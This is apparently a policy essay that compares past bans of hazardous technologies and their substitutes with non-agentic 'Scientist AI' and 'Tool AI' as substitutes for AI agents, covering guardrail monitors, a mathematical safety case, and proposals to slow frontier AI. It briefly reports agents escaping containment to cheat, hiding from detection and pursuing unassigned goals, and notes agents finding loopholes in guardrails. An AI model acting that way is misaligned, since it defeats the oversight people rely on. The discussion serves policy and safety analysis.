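| Lead in American aviation fuel, 2024 | Made at scale for some engines; tested for others | Competing fuel developers | Yes, no need to change fuels | Yes | No federal ban; airports must keep selling it |
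| Asbestos in the United States, 1989 | From none to accepted, depending on the product | Many manufacturers | Yes, lower costs in some uses | Mostly | Court overturned most of the ban; new ban in 2024 |
| Mercury in consumer products, 2013 | Mostly affordable | Many manufacturers | Little | Mostly | Bans with dates, applied unevenly |
| Mercury in vinyl chloride, 2013 | Unproven in existing plants | Catalyst developers | Yes, lower costs | Yes | Ban has no date |
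| Mercury in small-scale gold mining, 2013 | Shown to work, but too costly for many miners | Equipment makers | Yes, cheap extraction | Poorly | Reduction with no date |
| Incandescent bulbs in the United States, 2007 | Affordable, but many buyers disliked it | Bulb makers | Yes, if they preferred the light | Yes | Phase-out in steps |
| HFCs in European cars, 2006 | Shown to work in test cars | Honeywell and DuPont, for the one most carmakers chose | Yes, cheaper refrigerant | Yes | Ban worked after delays |
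| HFCs worldwide, 2016 | Made at scale for many uses | Patent holders in cars; nobody for natural refrigerants | Yes, lower costs | Partly | Phase-down under way |
| Reprocessing of reactor fuel, 1977 | Accepted by American utilities | Uranium suppliers | Yes, energy independence or a path to a bomb | Mostly | United States stopped; several allies continued |
| Highly enriched uranium in research reactors, 1992 | Tested for many reactors, missing for some | Mainly governments | Yes, better performance or bomb material | Mostly | Most converted or closed |
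| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nuclear arms in service, but only in a few states | Nuclear-armed governments | Possibly, if rivals disarmed | Poorly | Treaty, with a large secret violation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Other weapons in service, mostly no safer | Every army | Little | Use, probably; possession, poorly | Ban on use and transfer |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1998 | None for a genetic copy | Nobody | Very few people | Partly, by DNA tests | Many national bans, no worldwide treaty |

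The readiness of a substitute doesn't alone explain the outcomes. Governments cut CFC refrigerants when the main replacement was still at the first stage, while France and Japan kept reprocessing although a cheaper alternative was in daily use. European governments left CFC sprays on sale for years after American companies had replaced them.

The columns on users and detection help explain why restrictions worked worst for gold mining and biological weapons, where users could gain by continuing and others could rarely catch them. When the only gain was a lower price and the product passed through factories and shops, governments usually managed to enforce the rule, as they eventually did with CFC-11.

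Ownership of the substitute seems to matter too, though less consistently. Honeywell and DuPont supported limits on HFCs while they held patents on a replacement. No company had a similar reason to promote ethanol in the 1920s or hydrocarbon refrigerators in the 1980s, and it took a long time for anyone to champion either. But nobody owned the hydrocarbons used in American spray cans, and companies adopted them quickly because they were cheap.

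### What a dozen or so chosen cases can show

A substitute is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for a ban. Cloning was banned without one, and in the case of European spray cans, a finished substitute did not lead to a ban. One good counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim, so more cases would not change either conclusion.

A substitute, or at least the prospect of one, may still be close to necessary for banning a technology that many people depend on, though other cases could refute this weaker claim. None of the bans in the table ended a widely used and valued technology that had no candidate replacement. EPA came close to trying this in 1989, when it banned some asbestos products that had no substitute, and the court objected.

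The number of rows in the table is a very poor measure of how much a substitute improves the chances of a ban. Mercury fills three rows but could fill one or eight, depending on how its uses are divided. The table also omits most bans that failed or that nobody proposed, because they leave few records. If a lack of substitutes explains many of these cases, the table understates how much substitutes matter. Technologies that governments gave up early are missing too, and since these had few users who would have needed a substitute, including them would probably make substitutes look less important.

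Comparisons within a single law or treaty are more useful than the overall count, because the governments and often the hazard stay the same while the availability of a substitute varies. Two such comparisons, between batteries and gold mining in the mercury treaty and between sprays and refrigerators in American policy on CFCs, suggest that a ready substitute makes a strict rule more likely. Neither isolates the effect of the substitute, because the uses also differed in other ways, such as how easily governments could police them.

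## Non-agentic AI as a substitute for AI agents

In the cases so far, a ready substitute often made a strict rule easier to pass but did not guarantee that it would pass. Some people hope that non-agentic AI will likewise make limits on AI agents easier to pass, but nobody has finished building it, and it might not do what most customers want agents to do.

### Scientist AI and Tool AI

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a system they call Scientist AI. Researchers could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments, and companies could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's harmful actions. It might also help scientists find out whether it's possible to build a safe superintelligent agent. Bengio and his colleagues hope that if people can get many of AI's benefits safely, governments will find it "easier to coordinate on global regulations". They also warn that technical solutions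 alone can't prevent misuse, and that governments will need laws and treaties.

They argue that an AI could escape human control only if it combined intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for "Tool AI", which never combines high autonomy, generality and capability. A bot that bids in auctions by itself would qualify, as would a program that plays Go better than any human, because each does only one thing. Systems with two of the three features would be allowed but would need careful management. Tool AI therefore includes some agents, while Scientist AI by itself is not an agent.

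Aguirre thinks Tool AI could supply almost everything people want from AI, because human experts with powerful tools could make most of the same discoveries. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that humanity can wait and build more powerful systems once it knows how to make them safe. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole if the danger is large, but weaker for a patient who needs a cure now or a company whose competitors aren't waiting.

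### How Scientist AI would work

Developers first train today's language models to predict human-written text, then reward them for giving answers that people like or for completing tasks. Bengio thinks the models can absorb human drives such as self-preservation from the text, and learn from the rewards to flatter or deceive people.

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but with different labels. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in April 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Bengio gave the example of someone writing that the Earth is flat. The training data would record only that a person made this claim. Far fewer statements, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, would count as facts. The neural network would then look for the facts about the world that best explain all the data, including why some people say the Earth is flat. A user could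 ask how likely a statement is to be true, not just what a person would say about it.

The developers would also never adjust the network based on what happened after people used its answers. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the system, calls this "consequence invariance" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). If the network were rewarded for influencing events, it might learn to give false answers that brought about the rewarded events. Separate software would handle users' questions. Before releasing an answer, it would use the network to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, and it would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

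### What the safety case proves

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They define this as one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, even with the guardrail in place. Their main theorem is

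probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Untrained networks have random settings. If they are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the highest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

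The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C is finite. The hard question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and his colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 crucial moments with each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of networks make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

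They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are often related. For example, a predictor that fails to recognize one kind of manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 moments for the same reason, and then the share of dangerous networks could be closer to 1%.

The paper argues that C is small because training never rewards the network for consequences, so training would favor dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it. In practice, no one can calculate C or R directly. Experiments could show that R is too large but couldn't by themselves show that it is small enough.

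The safety case also leaves out several dangers:

- People could deliberately misuse an honest predictor, or trick it with carefully designed questions.
- The predictor could make an honest mistake because it had too little data or computing power.
- Someone could build an agent on top of it.
- Several predictors could interact in harmful ways.

The method for labeling text is still a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. The safety guarantee covers only hazards that an ideal reasoner could infer from the training data.

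LawZero says publicly that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but the paper supports a weaker claim. It gives reasons to expect that training for accuracy will also discourage coordinated deception. However, its accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, and they don't show that a Scientist AI of realistic size would be as capable as the agents it is meant to replace.

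### How ready the substitute is

Scientist AI is still only known in principle, the first of the six readiness stages. In April 2026 Bengio said that LawZero still had to build the system. It planned to train small models from scratch and to adapt larger existing ones. The adapted models would be cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees wouldn't apply to them. In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said developers were still building the guardrail. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on whether existing language models can detect when someone disturbs their internal signals. The experiment is useful background, but it didn't test Scientist AI.

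| Kind of AI | Stage in late 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow prediction programs, such as those for protein structure | Accepted by users | Nothing for their own tasks, but they do little else |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Known in principle | A working version, and companies willing to use it |
| Scientist AI as large as the leading models | Known in principle | A labeling method, successful small versions and far more money |
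| An agent built from Scientist AI | Known in principle | All of the above and its own safety case |

HFC-134a was at the same stage in 1987, but chemists had at least made it already. Scientist AI is not even that far along.

Money is a serious obstacle. Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He considered that enough for a proof of concept. Training an agentic version would take about as much computing power as the leading companies use, so it would need their help or very large sums from governments or donors.

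### Answers and actions

A doctor who wants to know the chance that a tumor is malignant needs an answer, but a company that wants someone to write, test and install a program is paying mostly for those actions, and only in small part for an accurate estimate of whether the program will work.

Agents have already taken over much of this work at some companies. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.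 That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a company that sells agents probably uses them more than most. But even if the true figure is half as large, a developer that went back to using AI only to answer questions would give up a lot.

Scientific research falls in between. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that a computer can often check a proposed solution in mathematics with almost no effort, while a test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik wants AI to keep revising hypotheses as results come in, with scientists choosing which experiments to pursue. Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar research cycle in 2025, in which Scientist AI would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories and people would carry them out.

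The delay from keeping people in charge of the actions depends mainly on how long each test takes. If a laboratory experiment takes 30 days and a scientist needs a day to choose the next one, human control makes each cycle only about 3% longer. If an automatic software test takes a minute and an engineer needs an hour to review the result, human control makes each cycle 61 times as long. Non-agentic AI could therefore replace agents with fairly little delay in much of laboratory science. It would be a poor replacement in software and in AI research itself, where agents already do a lot of the work.

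### A guardrail keeps agents in use

Bengio accepts that customers want agents, and LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for those agents. A guardrail is like a scrubber on a power plant, which makes burning coal less harmful and so makes it easier to keep burning coal. It doesn't replace agents the way hydrocarbons replaced CFCs in spray cans. If the guardrail works well, companies could cite it as a reason not to restrict agents at all.

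That might still be a good result, since a guarded agent is safer than an unguarded one. But BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* notes that it depends on companies choosing to install the guardrail. It also depends on the guardrail's capability, which the 2025 proposal requires to be at least equal to that of the agent it checks. An equally large guardrail would roughly double the computing power needed. Bengio suggested in 2026 that a guardrail might need less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm, but he also warned that a smarter agent could find loopholes in it.

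### Turning the substitute into an agent

A refrigerator owner can't turn HFC-134a into CFC-12. Turning Scientist AI into an agent would be much easier, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. A user could write a program that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The whole system would then pursue the user's goal, even though the predictor would still have no goals of its own.

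The closest historical comparison is uranium enrichment, where a plant that makes the safer fuel can also make material for bombs. A government that wanted to limit agents would also need to control access to powerful predictors. If a developer released one for anyone to download and modify, users could probably remove its guardrail. Keep The Future Human favors strict limits on such releases for this reason.

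LawZero is itself working on an agentic version. The same network would estimate both the chance that an action achieves the user's goal and the chance that it causes harm. Its developers would train it to avoid actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably, so that it doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can provide similar guarantees for this agent, but the July safety case covers only the predictor.

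A safe agent could do the jobs customers want done, so it would be a much better replacement for current agents than a system that only answers questions. But it would support a safety standard for agents rather than a general restriction on them. Europe's 2006 rule on car refrigerants was this kind of standard, since carmakers could keep selling air conditioners as long as the refrigerant met the limit.

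### Who gains from the substitute, and who gains from agents

A nonprofit is developing Scientist AI, and no large company has a commercial stake in it like the one DuPont had in CFC replacements. Bengio expects companies to want it if it proves both safe and capable. They might, but a company ahead in ordinary agents would have little reason to support a rule that favored a different design.

Aguirre expects Tool AI to be an enormous industry, with room for chipmakers and companies that make smaller, specialized systems. Some of these companies could come to support a limit on the most powerful agents. So far this is only a prediction about their interests, whereas American refiners had already paid for equipment to make lead-free gasoline when they defended limits on lead.

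Rivals that kept agents would also gain an advantage, which is probably the greatest difference from CFCs. Bengio blames competition between companies and between countries for the risks developers take, and says governments hesitate to regulate because they fear helping their rivals. The advantage may grow, since agents can help build better agents. METR (November 2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research.

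As in the treaty model, giving a country Scientist AI for free would not compensate it for giving up the military or economic lead it expected from agents.

### Agreeing on the harm and detecting violations

By September 2026, AI agents had done enough damage to make the problem hard to dismiss. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from the previous few months in which they escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents are good evidence that current agents can behave dangerously, but weaker evidence about the chance of a permanent loss of human control, which is the harm that would justify the strictest limits.

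People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe too high, while others think the benefits of powerful AI far outweigh the danger. Governments can act without complete agreement, as they did when they agreed on the first CFC cuts before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. But halving CFC use required a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI agents would.

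Scientist AI would also do little to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, a danger that now worries Bengio even more. In the April interview, he said this was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. An AI that honestly serves its owners could help such a group, so a country that feared a seizure of power would need more than a safer design.

A government could probably enforce a ban on selling AI agents, because a company couldn't secretly sell them to millions of customers. Agents that a company or an army used internally would be much harder to detect. The same model can answer questions or control an agent, depending on the software connected to it. Aguirre wants security features built into AI chips to help governments manage computing power. These features might reveal a large training run, but not necessarily what people did with the model afterward.

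Inspectors would also have trouble certifying the substitute. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that testing a system's answers can't easily establish whether its training was consequence-invariant. A regulator would have to inspect the training process, which companies usually keep secret.

### If other people keep building agents

One safe system doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments would still need to regulate because some developers would ignore the safer method. He proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others.

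A substitute could still make governments more willing to join such a treaty. As an invented example, suppose a government expects a limit on agents to deprive its country of 100 units of benefit, 40 from help with medicine, science and forecasting, and 60 from automated labor and an advantage over rivals. If non-agentic AI fully replaced the first 40, the loss would fall to 60. A government that valued the added safety at 80 units would now accept the limit, but one that valued it at 50 would still refuse. The substitute therefore matters most to governments that are already fairly worried.

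A working Scientist AI would also weaken the argument that limiting agents means giving up AI's benefits. That argument is already too broad, because protein-structure programs help biologists without acting by themselves. A Scientist AI would offer such help on questions that cross many fields, but it wouldn't satisfy a company that wants an AI to do an employee's job.

Finally, governments could regulate before the substitute is ready. They could begin with a modest binding rule, such as requiring an independent check on what agents do in banks, hospitals and power grids. Companies would then have a reason to pay for better guardrails, much as the first CFC cuts gave chemical producers a reason to pay for research. This suggestion is practical because LawZero needs outside money. A rule that nobody could meet might collapse, as California's zero-emission vehicle rule partly did, so existing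 monitors would have to be able to satisfy the first requirement.

Waiting for Scientist AI before making any rule would have the opposite effect, because developers of agents would have little reason to fund it.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

The best-known proposals of 2026 to slow frontier AI don't depend on a non-agentic alternative. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a different kind of AI.

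In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Companies could keep selling and using agents under this plan, so they would have no immediate need for a substitute. Even so, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

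Aguirre's proposal depends much more on an alternative than Amodei's does, because it would permanently rule out some of the most powerful systems unless developers could show that they were safe. Amodei's plan could still help create a market for an alternative. If a government could block risky training, developers would want designs they could show were safe, and a company that had ignored Scientist AI might then find it worth funding.
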